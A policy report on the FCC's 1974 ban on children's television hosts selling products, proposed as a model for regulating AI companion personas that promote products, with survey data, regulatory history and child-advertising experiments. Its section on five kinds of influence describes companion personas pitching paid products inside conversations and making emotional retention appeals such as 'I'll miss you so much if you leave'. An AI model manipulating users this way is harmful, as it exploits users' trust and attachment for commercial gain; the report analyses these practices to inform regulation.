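# Rules against characters selling to children on television as a model for regulating AI companions

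## What host selling is and what an AI companion is

Host selling is when a programme's own character or presenter promotes a product during that programme or directly next to it. For example, a cartoon bear rescues his friends, the show breaks for commercials, and the same bear tells children how good a cereal tastes. Broadcast policy in the United States has barred this since 1974. An AI companion is a conversational AI system designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, and it makes a similar kind of selling possible. A man who lives alone talks every evening with a companion called Mia. One night he mentions that he sleeps badly, and Mia recommends a $12-a-month sleep app whose maker has paid for the recommendation.

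### The television terms

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American broadcasters and enforces the rule. In a consumer fact sheet from the early 2000s, the FCC defined host selling as any character endorsement that has "the effect of confusing a child viewer" about what is programme and what is not. The ban restricts who does the selling. During a children's show, an advertiser may sell a cereal using an actor the children have never seen, and the show's character may sell the same cereal during a different show. Public stations carry no commercials, but they can still breach the rule if a sponsor's announcement right before or after a children's programme features that programme's characters.

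A related rule covers advertisements for products tied to a programme. In programmes made for children aged 12 and under, the FCC caps commercial matter, meaning air time sold to promote a product or service, at 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. If a station advertises a toy bear during the bear's show, the FCC treats the whole show as a program-length commercial and counts every minute of it as commercial matter. A half-hour weekend show is allowed five and a quarter minutes, so one such advertisement puts the station far over the limit. An advertisement for an unrelated product has the same effect if it also offers something tied to the programme. To avoid this, the station must put unrelated programme material between the show and the advertisement.

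Both rules rest on the separation principle, which is that an audience must be able to tell advertising from the content around it. A broadcaster or publisher can often satisfy the principle with a label or a visible break. The ban on host selling applies it strictly, because it bars the host from selling where a lighter rule would require only a notice.

In psychology, persuasion knowledge is a person's understanding of when and how others are trying to persuade them or sell to them. Adults have a good deal more of it than small children, but an adult who knows that companies advertise may still not notice that one reply in a long conversation is an advertisement.

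A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment to a character or public figure who does not know the person attached, such as the child's love for the bear. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has applied the word "parasocial" to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini and criticised the way companies market them to minors, according to AdExchanger's *Advertisers Probably Shouldn't Target Teens At All, Cautions Former FTC Commissioner*. The word only partly fits companions. The attachment is one-sided, since nobody is there to return it, but the bear does not know the child exists, while a companion answers the user by name and may keep a record of what the user has confided. That record gives sellers a considerable advantage they do not have on television.

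### Companions, personas and the people who use them

The persona is the named character, with its own voice and personality, that an AI companion presents to the user. It is distinct from the system that generates it and from the company that collects the money. Mia is a persona, and she can sell something only if a company has decided to allow it.

*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, counts as companions both dedicated apps such as Character.AI and Replika and general systems such as ChatGPT when people use them for emotional interaction. Goutbeek includes general systems because many people who come to rely on a chatbot as a friend or therapist first used it for work and grew to trust it over time. A definition based on how companies market their products would miss these users, and there are many of them. *The Rise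 of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, surveyed Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes and found that 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months, while only 8% had used Character.AI.

The broad definition makes any rule copied from television harder to apply, because television viewers can all see who the host is. Only 19% of the people in that survey had named their chatbot, and 16% had customised its personality. For many of the rest, the "character" is whatever personality the company gave its general assistant.

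In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a study, made with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Opinions of the companions varied widely by country, with almost half of the Australians who had one rating the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% of the Poles. Young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not determine whether loneliness had led them to AI or AI had affected their social lives.

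Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found a similar share in September 2026. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), more than a third of the teenagers and young adults Young Life surveyed in 11 countries had an AI companion, and most of those who did said it was easier to open up to than certain friends or family members. Goutbeek cites a higher figure from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. In its survey, 42% of high school students said that they or a friend had used AI as a friend, and 19% said that they or a friend had used it as a romantic partner. Both figures include students who reported only a friend's use, so they are upper limits on the students' own use.

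The FCC's limits apply only to programmes for children aged 12 and under. Gallup's youngest respondents were 15, so its 33% figure covers only people older than those the television rule was written to protect.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which reports a survey run at Elon University in May 2026, counts 27% of adult US internet users as users of AI companions, but its definition is broad. The survey screened 4,031 adults to find 1,000 who qualified. People qualified if they used AI chatbots at least occasionally and had, in the past six months, turned to one for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of the group had used AI to entertain themselves. Only 20% had used it for company when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or a little over 2%. However, 31% called their chatbot a friend, and 39% had told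 it things they would not tell other people. The lonely man with his Mia is therefore a minority case among adults, though a few per cent of US adult internet users is still millions of people.

Romantic use appears to be more common among young adults. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. Of those who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly talked with an AI romantic companion, according to Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*.

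### Five kinds of influence

People who worry about AI companions that sell things often mean quite different practices. There are five, and the television rule is more relevant to some than to others.

A *labelled advertisement beside the chat* is the most familiar form. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would bring advertising to the free version of ChatGPT, and Goutbeek notes that it committed to labelling the advertisements and keeping them apart from the replies. The television counterpart is the ordinary commercial in the break, which the FCC limits in length but otherwise allows. The rule against host selling never covered such commercials. The one exception is an advertisement beside the chat that uses Mia's name, face or voice, which would closely resemble the bear in the commercial break.

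*In-conversation advertising* is paid promotion placed inside the chatbot's replies. The legal scholar Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, gives the example of a user who tells a companion about stress and receives a prompt for a mindfulness app. This is the practice closest to host selling, because in both cases a trusted character promotes an outside company's product with no break between the ordinary content and the pitch. It is worse in a companion, which can fit the pitch to what the user said a minute ago, while a television character recites the same script to every child. This practice also has a shorter record than the other kinds. Goutbeek wrote in April 2026 that no major provider was placing sponsored content directly in its chatbot's answers, and Figueroa found that companion apps had not yet fully taken up the practice.

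Companies already have a *persona sell its own paid features*, as when a Replika persona sent a researcher a blurred selfie that only subscribers could see clearly. The host-selling precedent only partly fits this practice. As in host selling, a character is promoting a product, but here the product is more of the character. Broadcast television had nothing like that to sell, because children already got the whole show for free. The closest equivalent was the toy bear, which the FCC handled under its policy on program-length commercials.

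A *retention appeal* is an emotional message from a persona meant to keep the user talking, subscribed or paying. Goutbeek's example is "I'll miss you so much if you leave." In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users said their chatbot at times seemed to want to keep them talking. Host selling never included such appeals, because a presenter who begged children to come back tomorrow was not promoting a product, even though the station made money from their attention. Selling and retention are harder to separate in a subscription service, so this report counts an appeal to buy an upgrade as selling and an appeal not to cancel as retention.

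The last kind is *advertising elsewhere targeted with chat data*. The man tells Mia about his insomnia, Mia recommends nothing, and the next day he sees mattress advertisements on an unrelated website. The host-selling rule doesn't address this practice, because television sets in 1974 could not collect information from viewers. The practice still matters to the design of personas, because a company could profit from an affectionate persona that never promotes anything. Goutbeek points to research in which warmer, more empathetic replies led people to disclose more, and intimate disclosures raise the price of a targeted advertisement.

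### The argument from precedent

The case for borrowing the television rule is an argument from precedent. Regulators forbid a character to sell to children during its own show. An AI companion's persona has much the same relationship with an attached user as the character has with a child, so the regulators' reasons also apply to the persona. The law should therefore forbid the persona to sell to the user during their conversations.

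How far the argument for the rule extends to AI companions depends on why the FCC adopted it. The definition in the FCC's fact sheet mentions only confusion. If that is the whole reason, the rule protects people who lack persuasion knowledge, and a clear label would be enough for most adults. In 1974, however, the FCC also objected to advertisers taking advantage of children's trust in the characters. That reason applies to many more people, since a person can know that Mia is selling and still find her hard to refuse.

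The comparison between a companion's persona and a television character can also be challenged. An adult chose the companion, can leave it, and may welcome a tip about a sleep app from something that knows how badly he sleeps. In the Elon survey, 71% of companion users agreed that AI gives them good advice. The natural reply is that a ban on paid recommendations would still allow unpaid ones, and that the user can't tell which kind he is getting. That reply supports at least requiring disclosure. Experiments would need to test whether adults can resist a persuasive chatbot once they know what it is doing, and the case for a ban depends on how well they can.

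Hardly anyone seems to have made this comparison in print. Writers who want to keep sales out of companionship mostly start from other sources. Figueroa comes nearest, calling for a firm legal line between commercial and non-commercial conversation. He takes the idea of "contextual integrity" from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that each social setting has its own norms about what information may be shared and for what purpose. He also draws on a 2010 US statute against third parties who slip a second sale into an online checkout, the EU directive on unfair commercial practices, and the FTC's 1997 action against the cartoon camel that advertised Camel cigarettes. The camel resembles the bear, but it had no show of its own. Its makers drew it to sell cigarettes, so children had no earlier friendship with it for an advertiser to use.

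Goutbeek proposes that the EU restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional support, and bases the argument on therapists' professional duties and Europe's independent crash-test ratings for cars. American regulators have so far mainly asked companies for information. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from users' engagement and how they develop and approve characters.

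These other sources lead to different rules. The article of the EU directive that Figueroa relies on concerns hidden commercial intent, and a company could largely meet it by labelling Mia's recommendation as paid. Goutbeek's restriction would remove all advertising from the product, including the labelled box at the side of the screen. A rule modelled on host selling would fall between the two. It would allow the box but prohibit Mia from doing the selling, with or without a label.

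## The 1974 FCC policy against host selling

In the early days of television, the star of a show would often stop to praise the sponsor's product and then resume the entertainment "without a single camera cut" (Kunkel, 1984, *Children's understanding of television advertising*). The practice became known as host selling because the star was usually the host. By the time Kunkel wrote, advertisers had dropped that style and made separate commercials with the same character, so small children still saw a familiar face in both the show and the commercial.

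### The petition and the inquiry

In February 1970 Action for Children's Television (ACT), a Massachusetts group whose best-known figure was Peggy Charren, asked the FCC for three rules. Children's programmes would carry no sponsorship or commercials. Performers could not use or mention any product, service or shop by brand name. Every station would have to broadcast at least 14 hours of children's programmes a week, divided among three age groups. ACT thought that advertising itself made the programmes bad. It argued that advertisers paid according to audience size, so stations preferred loud, fast, violent shows that could hold the attention of every child from two to twelve, as Tamm (1977) records in the later court opinion, *Action for Children's Television v. Federal Communications Commission*. The proposed ban on brand names was the forerunner of the host-selling rule but much stricter,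 because it would have stopped a presenter from mentioning a cereal even if nobody had paid him to.

More than 2,000 letters supported the petition. About 20 opposed it, mostly on the ground that parents should control what their children watch. Broadcasters and advertisers objected that the rules would violate the First Amendment, that nobody could say exactly what a children's programme was, and that such programmes would disappear without advertising to pay for them. In January 1971 the FCC opened a formal inquiry, Docket 19142, with its *Notice of Inquiry and Notice of Proposed Rule Making* (1971). Despite its title, the notice proposed no rule. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who wanted one, called the procedure "Due Processing them to death". The FCC asked stations to list their children's programmes for a sample week and to state, if possible, whether the performers had helped to deliver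 the commercials.

The FCC received more than 100,000 public comments, which filled 63 volumes, and held six days of panels and oral argument. Meanwhile the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's trade body, gradually tightened its own code. In early 1974 three congressional committees questioned the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, about the delay. That June, after NAB officials had met Wiley privately, the NAB cut the advertising time its code allowed, restricted "host or hero selling" and required an "appropriate device" to separate programmes from commercials. Broadcasting (1974), a trade magazine, reported that Wiley and his staff were also meeting stations that did not subscribe to the code. On 24 October 1974 the FCC adopted its Children's Television Report and Policy Statement.

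### Confusion and trust

The FCC objected to host selling for two reasons. When the same character appears in a programme and in a commercial, young children find it harder to tell the two apart. The advertiser also takes unfair advantage of the trust that children place in the character. The FCC gave more general versions of both reasons in the Report's discussion of how much advertising children should see, which Tamm quotes at length. There it called children "far more trusting of and vulnerable to commercial 'pitches' than adults" and cited evidence from a report to the Surgeon General that very young children do not know that a commercial is meant to sell.

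A confused child may not notice that a commercial has started, or may notice but not know what a commercial is for. A four-year-old can see that the show has stopped and still take a cartoon bear's praise of a cereal as friendly information. A ban on host selling, along with a clear visual break, is a sensible remedy if children do not notice the change. But if they do not understand the purpose of commercials, the argument for restricting host selling applies to every commercial they see, whoever does the selling.

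After the FCC issued its Report, Action for Children's Television asked it to reconsider and prohibit all advertising during or next to programmes for preschool children. The FCC refused, mainly because it thought it unrealistic to demand better programmes from broadcasters while removing a major source of the money that paid for them. It did not dispute that the youngest children fail to understand commercials.

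A rule based on children's trust in a character would be different. It would cover older children too, because a nine-year-old who knows what a commercial is may still want whatever the bear recommends, and a label would not change that. It would also justify a much wider ban, because children still trust the bear when he appears in another programme or on a cereal box. If trust were the only reason for the rule, the law would have little reason to let him sell to his admirers anywhere.

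The FCC's policy bars a character from selling only during or next to the character's own show, when a child is most likely to confuse the story with the advertisement. These limits fit the argument that host selling confuses children better than the argument that it exploits their trust. They also make some sense on grounds of trust if a character's influence over a child is strongest during the story. In 1974 the FCC had no direct experimental evidence for that, or for the effect of host selling on confusion. Ten years later Kunkel could find only one experiment on the practice, published in 1975.

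This makes the policy harder to use as a precedent for adults. If the app labels Mia's recommendation as paid, the case for banning it anyway depends on trust, which had less influence on the limits the FCC set. The policy would also restrict Mia more than it restricts the bear. He can sell cereal during another programme, but every conversation with Mia would count as her own programme, so she could never sell anything.

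### The test

Under FCC (2000), a commercial is host selling if it runs "during or adjacent to" a programme and the programme's host, or one of its characters, does the selling. The term therefore covers a puppet or a cartoon rabbit as well as the presenter. NBC's standards manual, which Kunkel quotes, applied the network's own ban to any regular "personality, host, or character, whether live or animated". Neither wording makes clear whether the ban covers an actor who plays a character but appears in the commercial as himself. An AI companion company could create a similar doubt by giving Mia's voice to a "shopping assistant" with another name.

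The meaning of "adjacent" can be taken from the FCC's 1971 notice, in which it asked stations about commercials next to children's programmes and defined these as the ones shown after one programme ends and before the next begins. Suppose the bear's show runs from 8:00 to 8:30 on a Saturday morning. On that definition, a commercial in which he sells cereal would break the policy at 8:15, or at 8:31 if the next programme has not yet begun. At 8:40, in the first break of a different show, the host-selling policy would allow the same commercial, though many of the same children may still be watching. The policy requires only a change of programme and sets no minimum gap in minutes or hours.

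It is less clear how the FCC judges the effect on a child. Its consumer fact sheet describes host selling by its tendency to confuse, which could mean that someone must show that a particular commercial confused children. The definition from 2000 has no such condition. Most likely, the FCC presumes confusion once the character and the time slot match. That would be consistent with how it treated deception in general. The FCC's *Adoption of Standards Designed to Eliminate Deceptive Advertising from Television* (1971) cites its 1968 decision on a misleading NBC contest. In that decision, the FCC considered the likely impact on the whole public, including "the ignorant, unthinking and the credulous", and held that even literally true statements could deceive.

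On this reading, the policy is easy to apply. A station manager can check who appears in the commercial and what airs before and after it, without having to know what any child thought.

### How a policy statement binds a station

The 1974 document was a policy statement, in which an agency announces how it intends to use powers it already has. Unlike breaking a formal rule, going against the policy was not an offence in itself, but the FCC could take it into account when licences came up for renewal. Television stations had to renew their licences every three years by satisfying the FCC that they served the "public interest, convenience and necessity", the standard in the Communications Act of 1934. The FCC could refuse renewal or grant a shorter term as a warning, and a licence was often worth a great deal of money.

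The FCC wrote that it would examine stations' commercial practices in children's programmes case by case, and that excessive advertising would "raise a question as to the adequacy of a broadcaster's overall performance". In 1975 it changed the renewal form to make stations report how much advertising they ran in those programmes. It did not want to punish past conduct, but it expected every station to make a good-faith effort to conform by January 1976. If self-regulation failed, it would consider binding rules.

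The NAB's code supplied much of the detail. The FCC called the industry's new limits on advertising time comparable to those it would have considered adopting itself. It also let the industry try regulating itself first on host selling. But only about 400 commercial stations, roughly 60% of the total, subscribed to the code, and ACT argued that the NAB had no real power over even those. Tamm replied that the FCC was not relying on the NAB to enforce anything, and that each station owed the duty to the FCC directly, whether or not it had signed the code.

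That duty was older than the policy. In 1960 the FCC told broadcasters they were responsible for everything they transmitted, including advertisements, and that the duty was "personal to the licensee and may not be delegated". A station could not excuse a commercial by saying that an advertising agency had made it. Law students whose petition the FCC considered in its 1971 order on deceptive advertising explained why this was useful. The FTC mostly had to pursue one advertiser at a time, and in a case about Carter's pills 13 years passed between its first order and the end of the deceptive commercials, whereas the FCC dealt with a limited number of stations, all of which would need its approval again within a few years.

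Licensing also made the policy easier to defend under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court had let the government regulate broadcasters more closely than newspapers because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. An appeals court had held in 1931 that the regulator could consider a station's past broadcasts when deciding whether to renew its license, and that this was not censorship. Advertising had little constitutional protection in 1974, though the Supreme Court gave it substantially more two years later.

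Hardly any of this applies to AI companions. Their makers don't use scarce broadcast frequencies or need a renewable licence that depends on serving the public. A legislature could still forbid Mia to sell, but it would need another source of authority, and a court would probably treat the law as a restriction on commercial speech. If it did, lawmakers would have to show that the ban served a substantial interest and went no further than necessary, and a company could argue that a label would be enough.

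### The response and the court case

All seven commissioners agreed with the result, but they differed on how far the FCC should go. Hooks and Washburn wanted to move all commercials to blocks before and after children's programmes. Robinson thought the FCC had gone about as far as it should, and wrote that trying to influence what children want to buy was, within limits, neither a sin nor a crime. Charren immediately criticised the policy as inadequate (Community Video Report, 1974), and the lawyer Henry Geller, who later worked on ACT's appeal, criticised its vague wording.

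Some early evidence supported their doubts. Volunteers in 12 cities monitored children's programmes over two months for the *Children's Television Report Card, 1975* (Committee on Children's Television, 1975) and found hosts still selling products. The FCC had given stations until January 1976 to adjust, so this shows slow compliance rather than outright defiance.

ACT took the FCC to court and lost in 1977. It complained that Wiley had settled the matter privately with the NAB and that the public had no chance to comment on the agreement. The court thought the FCC's failure to invite comment was possibly "impolitic", but lawful. Judge Tamm reasoned that private talks could invalidate a decision about which of two companies should get a channel, because the companies would be competing for a valuable privilege. This case concerned general policy, and Wiley's predecessor had also met with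 ACT. ACT also argued that the FCC should have adopted binding rules. The court answered that an agency may reasonably try self-regulation first, provided that it considers the evidence and explains its decision.

The decision supports the host-selling policy less strongly than it may appear to, because nobody asked the court to strike the policy down. ABC and CBS joined the case, but the challenge came from people who wanted more regulation. Tamm remarked that the FCC might well have the power to go as far as ACT wished, which encourages regulators, but he did not have to decide whether a ban on host selling violated the First Amendment.

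### The FTC's attempt at a general ban

In 1978 the FTC's staff went much further, calling for a complete ban on television commercials aimed at children too young to understand that the commercials were meant to sell them something, as EBSCO's *FTC Conducts Hearings on Ads Aimed at Children* recounts. They meant children under eight. For older children, they proposed banning commercials for the sugary foods most harmful to teeth.

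The staff based their legal theory on the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". They argued that a commercial deceives a child who cannot know that it is a commercial, and that it is unfair to press a product on someone who cannot judge the claims made for it. Charren made a similar argument on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Children + TV Ads*. She said that advertisers were spending more than $400 million a year on selling to children, using the child as a "surrogate salesman" to persuade the parents.

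The FTC staff started from a fact the FCC had accepted in 1974, that the youngest children do not understand what commercials are for. The FCC had declined to ban advertising to these children because of the cost to programmes. The FTC staff proposed a ban, and at the hearings the presiding officer asked John Abel, a telecommunications researcher at Michigan State University, to estimate what the networks would lose. Abel (1979) calculated the losses from banning advertisements for sugary products, toys and restaurants in programmes where children made up various shares of the audience, including 50% and 30%. Small children watch many programmes along with everyone else, so a high audience threshold would miss much of their viewing, while a low one would take advertising out of programmes made for families.

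Broadcasters, advertisers and food companies fought the plan hard, and a *Washington Post* editorial mocked the FTC as a "national nanny". In 1980 Congress briefly let the agency's funding lapse and passed the FTC Improvements Act, which took away the FTC's power to adopt this rule on the ground of unfairness. The FTC dropped the proceeding in 1981. It accepted that children under six do not understand the purpose of commercials, but concluded that only a ban would help them and that a ban was impractical because they were a small part of nearly every audience.

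The 1980 restriction remains in the statute and extends to any "substantially similar" proceeding about children's advertising. It could hinder an FTC rule against AI companions that sell to children if the FTC based the rule on unfairness alone. The restriction would not affect a rule based on deception or one that Congress ordered.

### Why the narrower policy lasted

The best explanation is that the host-selling policy cost the industry very little. A cereal company could still advertise to the same children in the same break, as long as it hired a different spokesman. The FTC's plan would have taken away the company's whole child audience. Even within the industry, the idea of some special protection for children was not controversial. *Perceptions of Children's Television Advertising* (1974), a doctoral thesis completed some months before the FCC's Report, surveyed people from industry,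 government and ACT, and found that they agreed advertising to children needed special regulation but disagreed about how much.

The later history of the rest of the FCC's Report supports the same conclusion. The FCC had also told stations to make a "meaningful effort" to provide programmes for children, which costs money. Education Week (1982) reports that Charren told the commissioners in 1982 that their role was still unresolved. She said that 26 of the 50 largest markets no longer carried *Captain Kangaroo*, a well-known children's show, and that viewers in Phoenix could see it only at 5:30 in the morning. The FCC proposed weekly quotas of children's programmes in 1979 and abandoned them in December 1983.

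The policy was also easier to apply than the FTC's because it depended on which character appeared in which programme, while the FTC needed to know who was watching. A rule for AI companions that depended on the user's age or loneliness would face a similar difficulty, since a company may not know either. A rule about what the persona may do in the conversation would avoid this problem.

But host selling came back after an antitrust suit ended the NAB's advertising guidelines in the early 1980s. Kunkel reported in 1984 that a growing number of stations were showing commercials next to programmes with the same characters. He described broadcasters as "technically free" to do so and did not mention the FCC's policy as an obstacle, though the FCC had never withdrawn it. The three networks kept their own bans, but they left some commercial time for local stations to fill, and independent stations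 showed many old cartoons and could place the advertisements as they liked. For several years, then, the industry's code seems to have been the main thing preventing host selling, and the FCC's policy did little once the code was gone. If AI companies voluntarily promised not to let personas sell, the selling could likewise return once the promise lapsed if nobody enforced the rule behind it.

The FCC has since treated the policy as binding. It extended the restriction to some websites in 2004 and narrowed that extension in 2006, which would have been pointless if the original policy had lapsed. Its overhaul of the children's television rules dealt mainly with educational programmes (FCC, 2019). FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 47. Telecommunication § 47.73.4050 Children's TV programs* (2025) still listed the 1974 Report first under "Children's TV programs" in January 2025. The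 policy very probably still stands in December 2026, since the FCC would normally have to publish and explain a decision to abandon it. It applies to broadcasters and does not cover chatbots.

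## Experiments on children and characters that sell

Extensive independent research on advertising began only in the early 1970s, according to Bjurström's *Children and television advertising* (1994), a review for the Swedish Consumer Agency. Bjurström estimated that researchers had done more than a thousand studies since then, and those on children were mostly American. Very few dealt with host selling, probably because the NAB's code kept it off most stations, so researchers had little reason to study it. Charles Atkin tested it at Michigan State University in 1975, Kunkel did so for his 1984 thesis, and Hoy, Young and Mowen published an experiment on it in 1986.

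The FCC's two reasons for the policy, confusion and trust, lead to different predictions. If host selling confuses children, they should find it harder to tell a commercial from a show, or to say what the commercial is for, when the same character appears in both. If it exploits their trust, the character should make them want the product more, even when they know they are watching a commercial.

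### Atkin's Flintstones experiment

Atkin showed children aged 3 to 7 a commercial in which the Flintstones eat Fruity Pebbles, a sugared cereal. One group saw it during a Flintstones cartoon. Another watched the Flintstones cartoon first and then saw the commercial during a different programme. A control group saw the commercial during a Bugs Bunny programme and watched no Flintstones cartoon. Atkin then asked the children whether they remembered the Flintstones eating cereal and, if so, whether it had happened in the programme or in a commercial.

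Of the children in the first group who remembered the cereal, 25% placed it in the programme. The other groups were about as confused, however, and the children who had seen the commercial in a later programme were slightly more so. This counts against the confusion reason, but Kunkel pointed out several weaknesses. Atkin tested what the children remembered, which may differ from what they thought while watching. He also had to leave out those who did not remember the cereal, and there were considerably more of them in the two groups that had watched the Flintstones cartoon. And he analysed all the ages together, so the answers of seven-year-olds who understood commercials may have hidden the confusion of the three-year-olds.

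The experiment somewhat supports the trust reason. Children who saw the commercial during the Flintstones cartoon wanted the cereal significantly more than the control group did. But the control group had not watched the Flintstones that day, so the difference could come from watching the characters rather than from where the commercial appeared, which is all the FCC's policy concerns.

Atkin also tested whether an admired figure sells better than an ordinary one. He made two versions of a cookie commercial, one with an astronaut and one with an ordinary man, and found almost no difference in how much children wanted the cookies. The experiment was a poor test of trust, because 40% of the children chose the lowest of three ratings for how much they liked astronauts.

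### Kunkel's experiment

Kunkel tested 152 children from day-care centres and schools around Los Angeles, 72 aged 4 or 5 and 80 aged 7 or 8. Each child watched an 11-minute cartoon about either the Flintstones or the Smurfs, then the network's usual five-second announcement that the show would be right back, and then a 30-second commercial. In the host-selling version, the commercial featured the characters from the cartoon, with the Flintstones advertising Fruity Pebbles or the Smurfs advertising Smurfberry Crunch. Kunkel swapped the two commercials for the other children. Because both versions used the same cartoons and commercials, a particularly funny commercial could not explain a difference between them.

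An interviewer then gave the child five photographs, four from the cartoon and one from the commercial, and asked the child to retell the story with them. A child who understood the difference should have left out the photograph of the commercial. The interviewer next held up that photograph and asked whether it was part of the show, a commercial or something else. The interviewer also asked how much the child liked the cereal and whether the child would ask for it at the shop.

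| Measure | Ages 4–5, different characters | Ages 4–5, host selling | Ages 7–8, different characters | Ages 7–8, host selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the commercial out of the story | 31.3% | 24.2% | 63.9% | 42.1% |
| Called it a commercial when asked | 91.2% | 76.3% | 97% | 85.4% |
| Liking for the cereal, from 1 to 5 | 4.94 | 4.57 | 4.23 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ask their mother for it, from 1 to 4 | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.18 | 3.66 |

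Host selling made it harder for children to tell the commercial from the cartoon, a statistically significant effect on both measures. The older children's score on the story task fell by about a third, and they were at least as affected as the four- and five-year-olds, although Kunkel had expected host selling to confuse only the younger group. This is good evidence for the rationale that host selling confuses children, and it suggests that a rule protecting only preschoolers would be too narrow.

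Many children treated the commercial as part of the story but called it a commercial when asked directly. Kunkel thought they might have learned to use the word for anything about a product, without understanding that a commercial is separate from the story. Some said they could tell because "they told you about cereal". A child like this might well recognise the word "advertisement" on a chatbot's screen and still take what follows as part of the conversation.

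Host selling had no measurable effect on whether children understood what the commercial was for. Kunkel showed them pictures of a child buying the cereal with a parent, eating it, and watching television, and asked which one the commercial most wanted them to do. Only 24% of the younger children and 30% of the older ones first chose buying, while more than half of each group chose eating. Kunkel also asked what the cartoon wanted them to do. Among the younger children, 63% of those in the host-selling group chose buying or eating the cereal, compared with 50% of the others. He warned against giving that difference much weight, but it suggests that some children may have thought the cartoon was part of the advertising.

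The older children liked the cereal more after host selling and were more willing to ask for it. These increases were between 0.4 and 0.5 of a standard deviation, usually considered a small to medium effect. The younger children showed no such increase, perhaps because they already rated the cereal nearly as high as possible after an ordinary commercial. When all the children chose between three real brands, host selling raised the share picking the advertised one from 61.6% to 67.1%, a difference too small to matter much.

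Both age groups became more confused, but only the older children became keener on the product, and their understanding of the commercial's purpose did not change, so confusion alone does not explain the results well. A seven-year-old's fondness for Fred Flintstone could plausibly explain them, but Kunkel did not measure fondness or trust, and he wrote that the cause was unclear. His experiment therefore supports confusion as a reason for the rules directly, and trust only by inference. His journal article *Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials* (1988) reports the same main findings.

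The experiment also had weaknesses. The interviewers knew which version each child had seen. They also asked about the cereal within minutes, but a child at home may wait days for a trip to the shop. Both products were sugared cereals, and both sets of characters were famous cartoons.

In the swapped version, the younger children watched a Smurf cartoon and a Flintstones commercial. Eight of the 17 (47%) then chose Smurfberry Crunch, and seven (41%) chose the cereal they had just seen advertised. A difference of one child does not show that the cartoon outsold the commercial, but the result suggests that a character can sell without making a pitch, and that a ban on pitches would leave some of its commercial influence untouched.

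### When children recognise advertising

Researchers have reported very different ages at which children understand commercials, partly because they asked different questions. Ward, Wackman and Wartella (1977) asked four- and five-year-olds "What is a commercial?", and 10% answered correctly. When they asked what a particular commercial was meant to get the child to do, 62% answered correctly.

Picture tests were meant to let children show understanding they couldn't put into words, but the results depended on the choices offered. Donahue and colleagues asked children aged 3 to 6 to choose between a picture of a mother and child buying cereal and one of a child watching television. About 80% chose buying, but guessing would have produced 50%. Ballard-Campbell (1983) added a third picture, of a child playing with the advertised toy, and tested boys on two commercials. Among the four-year-olds,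 13% chose buying both times, compared with 33% of the six-year-olds and 80% of the eight-year-olds. Guessing would have produced about 11%, so the four-year-olds showed almost no sign of understanding.

On most of this evidence, children can tell a commercial from a show before they understand why it is there. Levin and colleagues found that three- and five-year-olds labeled short clips correctly about two-thirds of the time. Children usually come to understand that commercials are meant to sell at around seven or eight. Robertson and Rossiter (1974) interviewed 289 boys and found this understanding in 53% of first graders, 87% of third graders and 99% of fifth graders.

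Knowing that a commercial is meant to sell is only part of persuasion knowledge. The communication researcher Donald Roberts argued that a child must also realise that advertisers play up what will win viewers over and leave out what might not. Children take longer to learn this. Only a quarter of the 11- and 12-year-olds questioned by Ward and his colleagues could explain advertisers' selling and profit motives. This makes the FCC's special treatment of programmes for children up to 12 easier to defend than a cut-off at 7 or 8.

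In two experiments, the networks' separators, the short announcements before a commercial break, did not help children notice commercials. Palmer and McDowell (1979) stopped a tape at set points and asked children of about 5 to 7 whether they had just seen the show or a commercial. Those who saw the separators did no better than those who saw none. In Ballard-Campbell's experiment, boys were right 55% of the time at age 4, 65% at age 6 and 71% at age 8, with or without a separator.

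Ballard-Campbell then tested a more explicit separator, in which a voice said "OK kids, get ready for a commercial" while a red stop sign appeared, and a green "go" sign marked the return to the show. Correct answers rose to 76%, 80% and 91%. This is the best evidence here for a lighter rule than a ban, because a clear enough warning helped even four-year-olds. But the warning only told children that a commercial was coming, not what commercials are for, and he did not test it on host selling. In Kunkel's experiment, the separators featured the show's own characters, and few children mentioned them when explaining how they had recognised the commercial.

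### Whether recognition protects children

Children who understand what advertising is for tend to believe it less, but experiments suggest that this often does little to reduce their desire for the products.

Rossiter and Robertson (1974) asked boys in the first, third and fifth grades what they wanted for Christmas, once in early November and again just before the holiday. They also measured how well the boys understood commercials and how much they believed them. In November, the boys who understood commercials best and believed them least chose fewer toys advertised on television than the others. By late December, after weeks of toy commercials, that difference had disappeared. The boys presumably still knew what a commercial was, so repeated advertising seems to have weakened their resistance.

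Ross and colleagues tested a celebrity endorsement by showing boys aged 8 to 14 a commercial for a model racing car, either with or without a famous driver. The driver made boys of all ages prefer the toy more. Those aged 11 to 14 were more aware of the commercial's purpose and more sceptical of its claims, but this did not reduce their desire for the car. This is stronger evidence than Kunkel's experiment that more than confusion is involved, because the older boys understood what was happening and the driver still influenced them. However, the driver was an admired stranger and did not appear in a programme next to the commercial.

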